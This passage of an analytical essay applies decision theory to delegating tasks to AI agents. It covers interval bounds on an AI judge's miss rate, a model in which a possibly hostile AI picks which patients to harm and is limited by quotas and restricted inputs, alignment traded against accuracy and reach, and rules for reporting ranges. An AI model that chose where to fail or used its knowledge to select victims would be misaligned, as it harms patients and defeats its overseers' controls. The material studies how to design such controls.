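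A company that follows minimax regret can instead look at how much the new verdicts would reduce its largest regret, as Manski suggests. Judging 100 more tasks would cut that regret from 0.39 to 0.30 or less, whatever the verdicts. If the company fully trusts the bounds from its AI judge, further verdicts have no value for this decision, and its reviewers should spend their time testing whether those bounds are correct.

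### When the agent may be hostile

So far the miss rate has been unknown but fixed, but an agent with its own aims could choose where to fail. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) models a designer who delegates a risky treatment decision to an AI that is either fully aligned or fully hostile. The payoff is 1 if the treatment works, −1 if it fails, and 0 if the patient is not treated. The designer knows how often the treatment works in each group of patients, but not which patients it would help.

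The designer gives weight $\eta$ to the worst case, in which the AI is hostile and its inputs are as useful to it as possible, and $1-\eta$ to the best case, in which the AI is aligned. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) describes an argument for considering only these two cases. Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz proposed four axioms for choice under complete ignorance, which imply, under some regularity conditions, that only the best and worst consequences of each option matter. Minimax regret violates one of the axioms.

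Suppose the treatment would work for 40 of 90 patients. An unconstrained hostile AI could treat only the other 50, for a payoff of −50. The designer can limit this loss by fixing how many patients the AI treats, which is easy to check. With a quota of 40, the payoff is 40 if the AI is aligned and −40 if it is hostile. With a quota of 20, the payoffs are 20 and −20. The smaller quota reduces the stakes, but the possible loss still equals the possible gain. At $\eta = 5/8$, the designer would do better to treat nobody.

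The designer can improve this trade-off by restricting the AI's inputs. Suppose the inputs let the AI identify patients who are certain to benefit, but not any group with a success rate below one in three. At best, the inputs then separate 15 certain successes from 75 other patients, of whom 25 would benefit. With a quota of 15, an aligned AI treats the certain successes and scores 15. A hostile AI treats 15 of the others, of whom 5 benefit and 10 don't, and scores −5. The possible gain is now three times the possible loss, and the weighted payoff at $\eta = 5/8$ is 2.5.

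Fudenberg and Liang plot the best-case payoff against the worst-case payoff for every combination of quotas and input restrictions. The combinations that no other combination beats form what they call the risk-reward frontier. On this frontier, if a treatment usually fails, the designer lets the AI see evidence that it will work but may limit evidence that it will fail, because a hostile AI would use that evidence to choose its victims. The reverse holds if a treatment usually works.

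A cautious designer should also rely on the AI first for groups in which the treatment works about half the time. In their example, the success rates are 4/9 for patients aged 18–39, 7/10 for those aged 40–75, and 1/10 for older patients. Their formulas imply that the designer stops relying on the AI once $\eta$ reaches 0.56 for the oldest group, 0.71 for the middle group, and 0.90 for the youngest.

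These results require the designer to know each group's success rate. With the company's payoffs, the threshold for acting is a success rate of 5/6 (about 83%), but the company knows only that its overall rate is between 63% and 93%. It may also be hard to find inputs that are informative in one direction but provably not in the other. Fudenberg and Liang treat the limits on informativeness as free choices and leave open how to derive them from real data. They also leave partly aligned AI systems for future work.

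### Trading alignment against accuracy and reach

Most misalignment may be milder than hostility. People hire financial advisers despite disliking the fees, because the advice is worth more than the fees. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) builds on this comparison and models the principal as a Bayesian who weighs an agent's values against its accuracy and its reach, meaning the options it has that the principal lacks.

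Delegating every possible decision is provably very demanding. Even if the agent shares the principal's values, the principal must trust its estimates completely, meaning that if the principal learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least $t$, the principal must expect that too. If their values may differ, the principal must also come to share the agent's preferences after learning them. Delegating only one kind of decision requires much less.

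In one example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and always opening it earns her 2 on average. Bob can rule out one of the wrong values before choosing, but he values every outcome at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does. His choices earn her 1.92 on average over the 12 equally likely cases, so his better information doesn't quite make up for his different values. The paper reports a wider margin because its total leaves out two of the gains in its table.

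In another example, the box contains −400, 25, 100 or 225, and Alice would never open it. Bob gives less weight to large sums than she does and can again rule out one value. Before the fee, his choices would earn her about $23 a box. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that she should hire him even for a $50 fee, but on average she would then be $27 worse off than if the box stayed shut. Their scoring rule credits Bob with the losses he avoids, so the fee counts against him in the six cases where he opens the box and for him in the six where he doesn't, and these effects cancel out.

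The paper's example of reach is more convincing. Alice and Bob have the same values and beliefs, but Alice can reach only three boxes, while Bob can reach those three and two better ones. If Bob acts for her, the average payoff rises from 0.67 to 1.9, so she could accept some misalignment in exchange for his greater reach.

The agent's accuracy has different implications in the two models. For Herrmann and colleagues, a better-informed agent is usually a reason to delegate, while for Fudenberg and Liang it is also a reason for caution, because a hostile AI can use what it knows to do harm. A company that mainly worries about an agent cutting corners should find Herrmann and colleagues' model more useful. They also suggest learning by delegating repeatedly and watching the results, but note that this becomes less suitable as the stakes rise.

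### Who reports which end

A developer selling the agent would like to quote 7%, and a critic would like to quote 37% from the same records. Requiring them to report an interval doesn't solve the problem, because each can choose the assumptions behind it. The developer could assume that unjudged tasks miss at most twice as often as judged ones and report 7% to 13%, a range in which deployment is always worthwhile. The critic could assume that unjudged tasks miss at least as often as judged ones and report 10% to 37%. Manski calls it "conflating science and advocacy" when researchers choose assumptions to reach a predetermined conclusion.

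A reporting rule should therefore require both ends of the interval, the share of verdicts that are missing, every assumption used to narrow the range, and the interval without those assumptions. The company could report: "300 of 1,000 tasks have no verdict. The gap is between 7% and 37% with no assumption about them, and between 10.3% and 15.0% if our AI judge catches at least 75% of misses and passes at least 90% of successes." Readers who know how much harm a miss would do can then decide how to act.

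The choice of headline figure also affects which verdicts people collect. Suppose the developer had made complaints harder to file, and 30 of the 70 recorded misses had never received a verdict. The miss rate among judged tasks would fall from 10% to 6%, and the lower bound from 7% to 4%. The upper bound would stay at 37%, because those 30 tasks would count as possible misses. Losing a verdict never lowers the no-assumption upper bound, but adding a verdict of success always does.

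A regulator who wants developers to collect verdicts could use the upper bound by default and let developers lower it with evidence. This would be harsh on developers whose customers don't respond, and it would tempt developers to seek lenient judges. Someone other than the developer should choose which tasks to review and who reviews them.
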